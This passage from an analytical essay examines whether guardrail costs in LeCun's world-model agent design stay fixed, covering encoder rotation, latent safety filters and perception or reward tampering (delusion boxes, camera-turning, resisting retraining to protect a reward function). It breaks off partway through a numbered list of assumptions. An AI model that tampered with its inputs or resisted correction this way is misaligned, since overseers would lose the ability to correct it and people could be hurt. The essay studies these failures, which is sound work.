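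In 1982 the psychologist Christopher Adams showed that extended training can stop a goal-directed action from adjusting when the goal loses its value. Rats that had pressed a lever for food many times kept pressing it even after the food had lost its value. Byrnes attributes this to temporal-difference learning, which eventually makes the thought of pressing the lever attractive in itself, so the rat may press it without thinking of food.

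The closest match to habit in LeCun's design is the policy that learns to copy the planner. LeCun compares acting through this policy to "System 1", psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for fast, automatic thinking, and describes planned skills as "compiled" into it. If an agent had learned to press a lever for food and the food became worthless, a correct intrinsic cost would make the planner stop, but the policy could keep pressing the lever. Byrnes's explanation of habits suggests that the critic could cause the same failure. LeCun allows the states the critic evaluates to contain information about actions, so it could learn to favour pressing the lever for its own sake.

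The experiments show that an innate signal can be correct without controlling a well-practised action. They don't show which of these faults an artificial agent would have. LeCun's agent could recover by planning again and retraining the policy, but it would first need to recognize that the old action no longer served its purpose.

### Animals that work for a brain signal

In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in rats' brains and let the rats press a lever to deliver brief pulses of current. Rats with electrodes in some regions, especially the septal area, pressed the lever repeatedly although it gave them no food or drink. They largely stopped after the researchers turned the current off. An animal will therefore work for a brain signal even when the signal has lost its usual connection to something the body needs.

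It is less clear what the signal represents, though many people took the rats' behaviour as a sign of pleasure. In *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction* (2016), Berridge and Robinson separate the pleasure of a reward from the motivation to obtain it. They argue that dopamine helps produce the motivation but that pleasure does not depend on it, so an animal may work hard for stimulation it does not particularly enjoy.

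Many dopamine neurons appear to signal prediction errors, the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* (2010) describes a test called blocking. If a light already predicts a reward perfectly and then appears with a second cue, the animal learns little about the second cue because the reward is no surprise. Dopamine neurons follow the same pattern and do not respond when no reward follows the second cue.

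Artificially activating these neurons is therefore more like changing the error that trains a critic than changing the intrinsic cost, but the effect depends on how fast the neurons fire. In *Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons* (2024), stimulation at 20 pulses per second resembled a natural prediction error and did little to keep rats working once each burst required several presses. At 50 pulses per second, rats worked for it persistently and treated it as a specific reward, which is closer to an artificially low intrinsic cost. LeCun's design has no single quantity that serves as both the critic's training error and the intrinsic cost.

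The rats also had to receive the current before they learned to seek it, which fits Turner's argument about a drug that a person has never tried.

### Addiction as an error that learning cannot cancel

The neuroscientist A. David Redish proposed that some addictive drugs prevent a learned value from settling at the right level. In *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), he starts from temporal-difference learning, where learning stops once the value correctly predicts the reward. He then adds a surge of dopamine, D, which the drug produces whatever the animal expected. Leaving out his treatment of delays, the error becomes the larger of two numbers:

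δ = max(γ × [reward + V(next)] − V(now) + D, D)

The error can never fall below D, so each dose raises the estimated value a little more. For example, a drug might give an ordinary reward of 1 and a surge of 0.025, the sizes Redish used. If each update adds a tenth of the error, and we ignore discounting and later rewards, 1,000 doses raise the value from 1 to 3.5. An ordinary reward of 1 without the surge would leave the value at 1, however often the animal received it.

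In Redish's simulations, agents became more likely to choose the drug with experience, although a sufficiently large alternative reward could still attract them. As costs rose, they gave up natural rewards more readily than the drug. The slope of choices against cost was −1.5 for natural rewards and −0.8 for the drug. Redish doubts that real values grow without limit. In a version where dopamine became 1% less effective with every dose, the values stayed finite and the behaviour was similar.

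The evidence for his model is mixed. As it predicts, rats trained with cocaine release dopamine both at the cue and when the drug arrives. But *Disordered gambling* describes the results of human tests as less clear, and notes that similar learning seems to occur in gambling, which involves no drug. Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, still calls the definition of addiction elusive, so a single mechanism is unlikely to cover every case.

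More recent recordings also complicate Redish's model. *Generalized cue reactivity in rat dopamine neurons after opioids* (2025) compared how the same neurons responded to cues for an opioid and for a natural reward. The two responses were similarly strong, whereas Redish's model suggests the drug cue should produce a larger one. Both were also stronger than the responses to natural-reward cues in rats that had never had the drug. This looks more like a general increase in the pull of rewards than an overestimate of one value. In LeCun's agent, a configurator that raised the weight of every critic term would have a similar effect.

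Redish's mechanism does not transfer directly to LeCun's simplest critic either. That critic trains on recorded intrinsic costs, so an error of 0.025 in every record would shift its forecast by only 0.025. A critic that learns partly from its own later estimates is more vulnerable, because one error can feed into the next. In either case, Redish's model shows that LeCun's argument about correction depends on the correcting signal being sound. In the model that signal is faulty, so more experience makes the simulated addict's estimate worse.

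### Why both sides can use the evidence

Salt appetite is good evidence for LeCun's view that a fixed rule can guide an agent through a situation it has never met. An animal short of salt might die before it found the remedy by trial and error. The rule also works with learning, since the rats used a learned association between the lever and salt to decide what to approach.

The preference for sweetness shows the weakness of such rules. *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward* (2007) found that 94% of rats preferred water sweetened with saccharin to intravenous cocaine. Cocaine raises dopamine far more than saccharin does, so the result counts against theories in which the larger dopamine response eventually wins. Redish's model, however, allows a sufficiently attractive alternative to prevail. A preference for sweetness helps an animal find energy where sweet foods contain sugar, but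 it also leads the animal to saccharin, which has no calories. Byrnes would call this a flaw in the innate signal, not in what the animal learned from it.

Evolution had many generations to adjust animals' innate signals, and animals with badly adjusted ones often died or left fewer offspring. A designer could revise a robot's guardrails much faster, but would want to do so without comparable losses. The innate signals also evolved for the animal's own survival and reproduction, so they provide little evidence that a fixed cost could protect someone else.

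The salt rule has another advantage over a guardrail against hurting people, because it can use taste cells that respond to sodium and hormones that signal a shortage. The animal doesn't have to learn what either signal means. No comparable sensor exists for human injury, so LeCun's formula would have to detect an injury from the numbers a trained encoder produces.

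## Whether a cost computed from a learned representation can be fixed

LeCun's fixed costs are formulas that take a latent state as input, and a trained encoder produces that state. If c is the formula and o is the sensor data, the cost of a scene is c(encoder(o)). Freezing c ensures that the same latent state always receives the same cost. But further training can change which latent state the encoder produces for a scene, so the cost of that scene may still change.

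### A guardrail that fails without changing

The following example is not LeCun's, and its numbers are invented. Suppose the household robot's encoder describes every scene with two numbers. The first, z₁, rises as the robot's arm gets closer to a person, and the second, z₂, rises with the number of dishes on the table. The designer writes this guardrail:

G = max(0, z₁ − 1)

When the arm comes close to a child, the encoder outputs (2, 0), and the guardrail cost is 1. Engineers then retrain the encoder on more video. The new encoder keeps the same information but rotates the space by 90 degrees, so it outputs (0, 2) for the same scene. The guardrail cost is now 0, although the formula hasn't changed and the arm is just as close to the child. A 30-degree rotation would give a cost of 0.73, and a 60-degree rotation would be enough to bring it to 0.

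The robot would move as skillfully as before. Its world model trains with the encoder, so its predictions rotate too and stay equally accurate. Experience would not repair the guardrail, because the critic trains on the intrinsic cost, which is now 0 for this scene. LeCun's argument that experience corrects the critic therefore depends on the encoder continuing to give the fixed formula the numbers it was written for.

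### Why training towards a Gaussian does not prevent it

*LeJEPA* (2025), by Randall Balestriero and LeCun, describes a way to train encoders of the kind LeCun wants. One part of the training error pulls together the representations of related views, such as two frames of a video. On its own, this would let the encoder collapse, or give every scene the same numbers. A second part, SIGReg, therefore pushes the representations towards an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution with equal spread in every direction. Balestriero and LeCun prove that this distribution minimizes the worst-case risk on later tasks.

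Such a cloud has the same shape after any rotation. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, worked out what follows in a simplified world whose true state consists of N independent Gaussian numbers. Each number has a correlation of ρ with its value in the next state. For any encoder whose N output numbers have the required distribution, they proved that

average squared distance between successive representations ≥ 2(1 − ρ)N

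The encoder reaches this minimum only if its output is the true state, rotated or reflected. With ρ = 0.9 and N = 2, the minimum is 0.4. The encoder that outputs (2, 0) for the arm near the child and the one that outputs (0, 2) both reach it, so the training error gives no basis for choosing between them.

For prediction this is a strong positive result, because the encoder recovers everything about the state except its orientation. Klindt and colleagues do not apply it to guardrails, where the orientation matters. A designer who only monitored how often the guardrail cost was above zero would not notice the rotation, because in an isotropic Gaussian z₁ exceeds 1 in about 16% of scenes however the space is rotated. But after a 90-degree rotation, 84% of the scenes that used to have a cost above zero no longer do.

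The theorem does not show that an encoder in use will rotate. Two encoders trained from different random starting values would probably end up with different orientations. A single encoder that keeps training may drift only slowly, but this training error does nothing to correct the drift.

Klindt and colleagues also prove that planning in the learned representation gives the same plans as planning in the true state, provided the costs are rotation-invariant. A rotation-invariant cost stays the same however the space is rotated, so in the two-number example it could depend only on a state's distance from (0, 0). Such a guardrail would give the same cost to a table full of dishes as to an arm near a child.

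Real training only approximates the minimum. A further theorem covers this case, but it limits only the average error over all scenes. Suppose ρ is 0.9 and the first part of the training error is 0.01 above its minimum. The average squared difference between the encoder's output and the rotated true state is then at most about 0.059. If a hazard appears in one scene in 1,000, this limit would allow the encoder to misplace it by more than 7, while the distance from a harmless scene to the hazard in the example is 2. As with the critic, the average error can be small even when the error is large in the scenes where the guardrail is needed.

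In *DSReg*, Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026) present a method that removes most of the freedom to rotate a learned representation. They write that no test of the representations' distribution alone can detect a rotation of a Gaussian. They give the example of a household robot that has to slide a cup to the left without moving a knife beside it. If one learned number mixes the positions of the cup and the knife, a correction meant for the cup can also shift the knife. Their method also uses how each true variable affects the observations. It can rotate the representation until each number stands for one variable, provided that no two variables affect exactly the same set of observed quantities and that their effects do not cancel.

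However, the order and signs of the numbers remain arbitrary. The hazard at (2, 0) could still end up at (−2, 0), (0, 2) or (0, −2), and the guardrail would assign zero cost to all three. The method would not rule out the 90-degree rotation in the example, which only swaps the two numbers and flips a sign. But it would make the repair much easier, since somebody would only have to find out which number now tracks the distance to a person and whether it rises or falls with that distance.

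Actual encoders also differ from the ideal in ways that affect a guardrail. Das and Chaudhari (2026) found in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* that LeJEPA's representations are not spread equally in every direction. Ambiguous images tend to lie closer to the centre than clear ones. If the same happened in the household robot, a child half hidden by a curtain might be encoded at (1, 0) instead of (2, 0), and the guardrail cost would be 0. A guardrail with a threshold could therefore assign its lowest cost to the hazards the robot sees least clearly.

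### Costs that a picture defines

A designer can avoid the rotation problem by giving the goal as a picture. The encoder turns the picture into a latent state, and the cost is the distance between that state and the predicted one. Rotations and reflections don't change distances, as *SplitJEPA* (2026) notes in its analysis of LeJEPA.

Suppose the goal picture, a bare table with nobody near it, is encoded at (0, −1), and the present scene is at (2, 0). The squared distance is 4 + 1 = 5. After the rotation, the goal is at (1, 0) and the scene is at (0, 2), so the squared distance is still 1 + 4 = 5. The distance stays the same only if the robot encodes the goal picture again after the rotation. If it kept the goal's old coordinates, (0, −1), the squared distance would change to 9.

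A goal picture does not help if the encoder loses a feature. A bare table with the robot's arm pressed against a child might be encoded at (2, −1), a squared distance of 4 from the goal. If a later encoder drops the first number, it encodes both this scene and the goal picture as −1. The distance is then 0, so the robot would have reached its goal while hurting the child. No formula applied to the remaining number could tell the two scenes apart.

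SIGReg is supposed to keep the encoder from wasting dimensions in this way, but Das and Chaudhari show that it is a weak check. They constructed sets of 256 representations, each with 64 numbers, that varied in fewer than 64 directions, and adjusted them to score as well as possible. The statistical test behind SIGReg accepted all the sets that varied in 48 directions and 90% of those that varied in only 32. With 1,024 representations at a time, it rejected the sets that varied in 48. Even a perfect regularizer, which would make the encoder use all its numbers, would not ensure that one of them tracked the distance to a person.

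### How fixed the cost has to be

In 2023, in the discussion under his reply to LeCun, Byrnes asked how the intrinsic cost could be immutable when the latent variables it takes as input keep changing through self-supervised learning. Leventov answered that mutability is a matter of degree, and that an "immutable" module is one that engineers change very slowly, from one version of the agent to the next. He said they could also slow the world model's learning so that the critic, the tools for inspecting the agent and people's understanding of it could keep up. He thought the highest levels of the world model might have to stay practically unchanged within a version, perhaps for five years or more.

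This is a reasonable answer if somebody adjusts the guardrail as the encoder changes, but slow change alone does not help. An encoder that rotated by a tenth of a degree per day would lower the cost of the hazard at (2, 0) from 1 to 0.61 within a year and to 0 after 600 days, without a noticeable change on any one day. Leventov also concedes in *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* that a robot able to tamper with itself could change even the "immutable" cost module.

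The simplest remedy is to stop training the encoder. The cost is then a fixed function of the sensor signals, and no rotation can occur. The same room can still produce a different cost if somebody moves the camera or the lens gets dirty, because the signals change. Freezing the encoder also makes any mistakes permanent, such as confusing a person under a blanket with a pile of laundry.

Engineers could give the robot two encoders, a frozen one for the guardrails and another that keeps learning about new homes. The planner needs the guardrail cost of future states, so the world model would also have to predict the frozen encoder's output, and those predictions would still be learned.

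The agent can compute some costs without an encoder, using a formula that takes battery charge, motor temperature or the force on the arm directly from a sensor. The world model still has to predict future readings, but the robot can easily check these predictions. If it expected a force of 5 newtons and the sensor measures 40, the prediction was wrong, and no trained module can mask the error. But such formulas cover only what a sensor measures. The force limit was a cost of this kind, and it missed the resident's fall on the wet floor.

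For harms without a sensor, designers can train a readout, a small network that estimates from the latent state whether a harm is present, and then freeze it. Byrnes's guess at an empathy cost was similar, though it used video frames. The frozen readout keeps its errors, and it fails if the encoder's representation rotates. Engineers can retrain it on the same labelled scenes whenever the encoder changes, which keeps the examples fixed but changes the formula. If the representation has only rotated, about N suitable scenes are enough. Engineers could encode them with both the old and new encoders, calculate the rotation, and rotate the guardrail to match. They might not notice a more complicated change in scenes outside the collection.

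Designers could also train a decoder that translates the latent state into named quantities, such as the distance between a knife and the nearest person. They could then define the guardrail using those quantities and check the decoded distance against a physical measurement. This has some of the advantages of a readable world model, but the decoder is still learned. Leventov suggested networks that translate latent states into text, though he did not know how to begin training them alongside the critic.

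*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) shows how much can depend on the decoder. In a simulated task where an agent pushes a block, a linear decoder was trained to estimate physical quantities from the latent state. Its estimates of the block's location had a correlation of 0.986 with the true values, but its estimates of the block's angle had a correlation of only 0.902. A small non-linear network raised the correlation for the angle to 0.990, so the latent state did contain the information, but the linear decoder recovered it less accurately. In a task with a robot arm, images decoded from predicted states kept the general layout of the scene but partly lost finer details, such as the angle of the gripper, which could be the most important detail if the robot were holding a knife.

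### Which costs working planners use

The planners closest to LeCun's design already compute a cost from a learned representation. All three in the table use a goal image.

| Planner | Encoder | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Trained earlier on images, then frozen | Squared distance to the goal |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | Trained earlier on video, then frozen | Sum of absolute differences from the goal |
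| LeWorldModel | Trained with the world model, fixed during planning | Squared distance to the goal |

*DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence that a fixed cost formula depends on its encoder. The experiment changed the encoder but kept the cost formula and planning method the same. The table shows how often the planner reached the goal in 50 trials of each task.

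| Encoder | Maze | Passing a wall | Robot arm | Pushing a block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, separate features for each image patch | 98% | 96% | 92% | 90% |
| DINO, one list of numbers per image | 96% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| R3M | 94% | 34% | 40% | 42% |
| ResNet | 98% | 12% | 6% | 20% |

With the robot arm, the same formula led to success in 92% of trials with one encoder and 6% with another. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the weaker encoders lose spatial detail because they compress the whole image into a single list of numbers. This weakness did not show up in the maze, so success on an easy task is weak evidence that a cost will work on a harder one. The researchers also had to train a new world model for each encoder, so some failures may come from worse predictions rather than the cost itself.

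Even with the best encoder, the agent succeeded in only 34% of trials when it had to push shapes that were missing from its training. The other methods succeeded in 18% at most. Zhou and colleagues think the task was difficult because the model could not precisely infer the physical properties of unfamiliar shapes, which is again partly a problem of prediction.

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes V-JEPA 2-AC, which controls real robot arms. Its world model learned from less than 62 hours of robot video, and the researchers tested it in two laboratories that did not appear in that video. It moved the arm to the right place in every trial. It picked up and correctly placed a cup in 80% of trials and a box in 65%, but when the task was only to grasp the box, it succeeded in 25%. For picking and placing, people had to supply two intermediate pictures as well as the final one.

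In one test, the researchers also mapped the cost of a single movement and found it was lowest for a movement about half as long as the correct one. The arm would still have moved in the right direction, and because the planner makes a new plan after each action, the arm could cover the remaining distance later. A slightly inaccurate cost is tolerable when the robot can approach its goal in small steps, but less so in a guardrail, where stopping halfway might be too late.

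In tests by Maes and colleagues, LeWorldModel did better than DINO-WM at pushing a block and moving a two-jointed arm, but slightly worse at a task with a robot arm and a cube. It also did worse at the easiest task, moving between two rooms. The researchers suspect that SIGReg caused this last result, because it pushes the representation of a very simple world to spread over many dimensions.

In another test, objects jumped to a new place or changed colour. LeWorldModel's prediction error rose sharply after the jumps, but the increase after colour changes was smaller and not statistically significant. A weaker response to colour is sensible for predicting movement, but a guardrail against touching a stove that glows red would need a representation that distinguishes colours.

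None of these planners has a guardrail, and their costs depend only on the last predicted state. A plan that knocks over a glass on the way to the goal therefore gets no higher a cost than a careful one, unless the broken glass is visible in that state.

### Safety filters on learned representations

Robotics researchers have built something closer to a guardrail. A latent safety filter checks each action that a robot's main policy, or a person controlling the robot, proposes and replaces it if the action would lead to a failure. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built one in four steps:

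1. They trained a world model on recorded observations and actions.
2. They trained a classifier on labelled observations. It gives a latent state a positive score, ℓ(z), if the state is safe and a negative score if it is a failure, such as spilled sweets.
3. Using simulated sequences from the world model, they trained a safety value V(z) = min{ℓ(z), highest V(next z) over all actions}.
4. They trained a backup policy along with V. It takes over when V is negative.

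Suppose a robot has just yanked an open bag of sweets upwards. Nothing has spilled yet, so ℓ is 0.6. But the sweets will fall out whatever the robot does now, and that scores −0.8, so V is already −0.8. Like LeCun's critic, V covers harms beyond the end of a short plan, but it forecasts the score at the worst moment to come.

The filter reduced safety violations by 63.6% compared with the same imitation-trained policy without it. Its monitor reached an F1 score of 0.984, where 1 would mean no missed failures and no false alarms. In simulation, the filter also balanced safety and task completion better than methods that treated safety as an extra cost, which supports reading LeCun's guardrails as constraints. On a real robot arm, it corrected a human operator's movements just enough to prevent spills, and it still worked with new bag colours and backgrounds.

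These results show that a learned guardrail can be useful, although more than a third of the violations remained. Nakamura and colleagues state that even a perfect solution for V would guarantee safety only relative to the data that trained the world model and the classifier. The robot would do its best to avoid what its own representation encodes as failure.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) states that a filter can distinguish only what the encoder keeps. If a scene with a knife behind a bowl and a scene without the knife have the same representation, the filter must either block reaching for the bowl in both, which is needlessly cautious when there is no knife, or allow it in both, which is dangerous when there is one. The paper also cites a 2025 study in which a filter failed because the representation lacked the relevant information.

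The same paper compares three places where safety labels can enter the training:

- Engineers train a classifier on top of a frozen world model. The representation stays put, but the classifier cannot recover a feature that the encoder has dropped.
- Engineers add the labels to the world model's training. The encoder then has to keep whatever predicts the labels. This is safer than training the encoder to lower the cost, because hiding a child from the guardrail would increase the error in predicting the labels.
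- Engineers train a separate encoder on the labels alone and leave the world model unchanged. This encoder may keep a hazard that the main one loses, but it has no reason to keep a hazard that nobody labelled.

A hazard missing from the training data can defeat a filter even when the encoder works well. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, describe a simulated car that has to avoid two areas, one of which it never enters in the training data. When the world model predicted a route into that area, the car jumped to a safe place in the prediction, so the filter treated the route as safe. Seo and colleagues warn that such predictions can also make a filter miss known hazards.

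Their remedy is to treat uncertainty as a failure. As in Sikchi and colleagues' pessimistic planner, the uncertainty, u, is the disagreement among several networks' predictions. The safety score becomes

min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)}

where ε is the highest acceptable uncertainty and κ sets the scale. Suppose a predicted state has a score of 0.8, u is 0.5, ε is 0.3 and κ is 2. The second term is −0.4, so the filter counts the state as a failure even though the classifier rates it safe. In tests that included a real robot arm playing the block-stacking game Jenga, the method steered the robot away from both familiar and unfamiliar failures.

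Seo and colleagues choose ε so that the filter classifies a set share of familiar transitions as familiar. This limits false alarms but not the number of unfamiliar hazards that get through, because the calibration data contain no such hazards. The method also depends on the encoder, since all the networks receive the same latent state. If that state leaves out the knife behind the bowl, their predictions may agree perfectly and all omit the knife.

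*AnySafe* (2025) lets the user adjust a filter by supplying a picture of what the robot should avoid, the opposite of a goal picture. Engineers could keep the picture as the fixed part of the guardrail and encode it again whenever the encoder changed, although they would also have to retrain the filter. But a single picture of a broken glass doesn't specify whether the robot should avoid broken glass, broken things in general or glass on the floor.

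### Goals that outlast a model of the world

Philosophically minded AI researchers described the general problem before anyone had built these systems. In 2011, Peter de Blanc used the term "ontological crisis" for what happens when an agent's goal refers to the states of one model of the world and the agent then adopts a better model in which those states no longer exist. He proposed matching the states of the two models so that their predictions agree as closely as possible, and then using that match to translate the goal into the new model.

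This would not always be enough for the rotated guardrail. In the simplified world of Klindt and colleagues, every number changes over time in the same way, so many different matches between the two sets of numbers fit equally well. The robot's actions might identify the right match if they affected the distance to a person and the number of dishes differently. Encoding the same labelled scenes with both encoders would identify it more directly, because the scenes connect both sets of numbers to the same events.

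John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, described a harder version of this problem in 2020, which he called the pointers problem. He argued that people value things in their own models of the world, and that these may have no exact counterpart in an AI's model. Rotation is easier to deal with because the representation still contains the distance to a person, and somebody only has to find it. If "hurt" includes humiliation, there may be no combination of the encoder's numbers that corresponds to it, and freezing the encoder would not create one.

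Even if the representation contains the right information, designers still have to train a readout that uses it. The Alignment Research Center set out this problem in 2021 under the name "eliciting latent knowledge". People can label only what they can judge, so a readout trained on their labels may learn to report what the agent's model contains, or it may learn to predict what the labellers would conclude. Either readout would fit the training data equally well as long as the labellers are right.

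In the household robot, the latent state might combine a camera image of a blanket with a faint sound of breathing, while the labellers saw only the image and marked the scene as empty. A readout that learned to predict their labels would classify the scene as empty, and the guardrail would assign no cost to putting a heavy box on the blanket. The difference between predicting the labels and detecting people would matter even more if the robot could influence what the camera showed. Labels based on better evidence, such as a later check under the blanket, would help to distinguish the two kinds of readout, but only in the cases that somebody thought to check.

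## Whether the agent would tamper with the perceptions its costs are computed from

Even if a formula interprets the encoder's numbers correctly, its result depends on what the encoder receives. Suppose a child is reaching for a hot pan, and the household robot's guardrail gives a burn a cost of 10. Moving the pan takes 5 units of effort, and turning the camera to the wall takes 1. The robot will move the pan if its predicted states describe the room, but it will turn the camera if they describe the picture the camera will send.

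| Plan | Total if states describe the room | Total if states describe the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Move the pan | 5 | 5 |
| Turn the camera away | 11 | 1 |
| Do nothing | 10 | 10 |

The robot moves the pan if the states describe the room, but if they describe the picture, it turns the camera away, because a picture of a wall contains no burn. This is perception tampering, in which the agent lowers its measured cost by changing what it perceives instead of the state of the world. The formula is the same in both cases, and the world model's predictions may be perfectly accurate.

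A learned state may fall between the two. If the robot's world model still assigns probability p to a burn after the camera turns, the cost of turning away is 1 + 10p. The robot then moves the pan only if p is above 0.4.

LeCun wants the world model to fill in what the sensors miss, so the child should remain in the predicted state. But in the training he proposes, the model learns to predict the encoder's output for later sensor data. If the encoder treats each picture separately and the next picture shows a wall, the correct prediction is a wall. DINO-WM's cost compares pictures that are encoded separately. An agent with such a cost could in principle satisfy it by holding a photograph of the goal in front of the lens.

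Experience might not correct the robot. With the camera facing the wall, the intrinsic cost stays at 0 while the child burns her hand. The memory stores that 0, and the critic learns that turning the camera away leads to a low cost.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, gave the problem a general form. Their delusion box is any mechanism that lets an agent change its inputs before they reach it. With each action, the agent also sends the box a program, which can replace the whole observation. They considered four idealized agents with unlimited computing power:

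- The reward-seeking agent receives its reward as part of its observation. It programs the box to show the highest reward, 1, at every step.
- The goal-seeking agent has a goal that depends only on its observations. It programs the box to show the shortest sequence that satisfies the goal.
- The prediction-seeking agent wants to predict its next observation correctly. It makes the box produce something easy to predict.
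- The knowledge-seeking agent wants observations that rule out as many theories of its environment as possible. It avoids constant use of the box, which would cut it off from the world it wants to learn about.

The argument for the reward-seeking agent is short. Let P be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and r̄ the average reward it expects without the box. Using the box is worth at least P per step, because the box gives a reward of 1 if it exists. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P). The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

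P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

The threshold is about 67% if r̄ is 0.5 and about 91% if r̄ is 0.9. A well-rewarded agent needs more evidence, but it can get that evidence by exploring.

The goal-seeking agent will tamper at a much lower probability that tampering will work, because its reward for reaching the goal halves with every step of delay. If real work takes 10 steps and faking the perceptions takes 2, a probability above 1 in 256 is enough. Ring and Orseau offer these results as arguments, not complete proofs.

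A robot that stares at a wall may endanger more people than the child, because it could resist anyone who tried to turn its camera back. Ring and Orseau also let the environment rewrite the agent's code. A reward-seeking agent that already gets the highest reward from its box can then lose reward only if its code is changed. Under simplified conditions, the best such agent behaves exactly like one whose only aim is to preserve its code. They suggest that a goal-seeking agent might look for a safe place to use the box, by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats.

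LeCun's agent differs from the reward-seeking agent because it calculates its own cost instead of reading it from a sensor. A planner that calculates its cost by comparing pictures is closer to the goal-seeking agent.

### Costs defined over a model of the world

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proposed that an agent should infer a model of its environment and then calculate its utility from that model. He uses his dogs as an example. They are out of sight, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he wants them to be well. Watching a film changes his observations but not his beliefs about the dogs. He has no reason to fool himself, since that would make it harder to look after them.

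His first worked example has three switches, each on or off. The agent can see two of them and earns 1 whenever it correctly guesses the third. The switches follow a pattern that has a 1% chance of breaking at each step. The agent also has a delusion box, which lets it replace both visible readings with anything it likes.

Replacing the readings gains the agent no utility, because the utility depends on the third switch in the agent's model. It also makes the agent's guesses worse. The hidden switch copies a visible one a step later, so the agent can always guess correctly while it keeps watching. If it stops, it has to extrapolate the pattern, and with Hibbard's numbers its accuracy falls to about 96% after 7 steps, 72% after 70 and 50% after 700, which is no better than chance. Hibbard proves that the agent in this example will not use the box.

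He acknowledges that examples do not prove the result for a broad class of agents. In a perfectly predictable world, an agent with an accurate model would have no reason to keep watching. The agent also fails if the designer's description of what matters does not match something in the learned model. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a shorter note on his proposal, points out that an inaccurate model causes simpler failures first, just as somebody who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while drying his hair.

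*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) argues that a utility function over states does not guarantee that an agent won't tamper with its perceptions, because some such functions directly favour self-delusion. For example, if the household robot's state includes both the room and the picture, a designer could accidentally write a guardrail that reads the part describing the picture.

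If a world model averages over its uncertainty, the agent can also lower its cost by becoming less certain. In the rotation example, the guardrail is max(0, z₁ − 1), where z₁ is 2 when the robot's arm is close to a child and 0 when it is not. If the robot turns its camera away and considers both equally likely, the expected cost is 0.5. But a world model that outputs one average state gives z₁ = 1, so the guardrail cost is 0. LeCun's plan for a world model that predicts several separate futures would avoid this, provided the agent calculates the cost of each future before averaging.

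### Tampering with the function and tampering with its input

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) separates two problems that people often call wireheading. In reward-function tampering, the agent changes the program that calculates its reward, or the feedback that updates it. In input tampering, the program stays the same but receives misleading information. For example, a self-driving car might find a GPS bug that makes it appear to have arrived, and then stop driving.

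They analyse both with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. An agent can have a reason to influence something for the sake of its reward only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of its actions to the reward. In the kitchen, one path runs from the robot's action to the child's safety, then to the picture and the cost. Another runs from the action to the camera's direction, then to the picture and the cost. Removing the second path would remove the reason to turn the camera. The diagrams can rule out an incentive but cannot prove that one exists, because an arrow shows only that an effect is possible.

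Everitt and colleagues illustrate function tampering with an agent on a grid that should bring diamonds, but not rocks, to a goal area. One square holds the value of a diamond and another holds the value of a rock. The agent can switch either value between +1 and −1 by standing on its square. The values start the wrong way round, and walking past the user corrects them. The table shows what three ideal agents do, assuming the grid has one diamond and two rocks and all of them fit in the goal area.

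| Agent | Behaviour | Reward it measures | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes whatever reward it will receive | Sets both values to +1 and collects everything | 3 | −1 |
| Plans with its present function and foresees how changes would alter its later actions | Avoids the user and collects the rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Plans with its present function and ignores such changes | Accepts the correction and collects the diamond | 1 | 1 |

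The second agent has no reason to seek a reward function that gives higher rewards, because it evaluates every future with its current function. But it has a reason to protect that function, even from correction. The third agent neither seeks nor avoids changes to its function. These results require the reward function to be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. They also require the reward to depend on the state of the world and not on the function's later settings.

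A different design treats the user's feedback as evidence about the intended function. Such an agent has an incentive to seek informative feedback, so it visits the user as soon as possible. Everitt and colleagues warn that it might also interrogate the user by force. The agent interprets the evidence using assumptions that the designer has to supply, and if those are wrong, it may ignore a valid correction.

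None of these designs stops the agent from feeding false inputs to the function it keeps. In a second grid, the agent can attach pictures of diamonds to its lens. Planning with the current function doesn't prevent this, because that function gives the pictures a high score.

Everitt and colleagues discuss two remedies for input tampering. The first is to calculate the reward from the whole history of observations and actions. In their grid, a reward function could give a reward only if the agent took one step up, then one to the right, and stopped. This would work, but a designer who already knew the right actions could program them directly. A useful reward function would have to recognize a finished task from many histories.

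The second, based on Hibbard's proposal, calculates the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world. If the agent ignores changes to its predictive model when it plans, it has no reason to tamper with that model. But the reward function must still interpret the beliefs correctly, and the beliefs must contain what matters for the task. An agent that foresees changes to its model may have a reason to prevent them. Such a robot could resist having its encoder retrained, because its fixed formula might judge scenes differently afterwards.

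### Whether the agent can tell the signal from what it stands for

Hibbard's agent starts with a utility function defined in terms of something in the world. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, consider an agent that must learn its goal from the rewards it receives. They argue that this agent faces an ambiguity that no observation can resolve in the designer's favour.

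In their example, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 showing how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. Two hypotheses explain all the agent's past rewards equally well: the reward is the number on the box, or it is the number the camera reads. The agent can test them by putting a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera. It then receives a reward of 1 whatever the box displays. This contradicts the first hypothesis, while the second will always be right because every reward comes through the camera.

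The argument rests on six assumptions, in paraphrase:

1. The agent can think of hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a human can.
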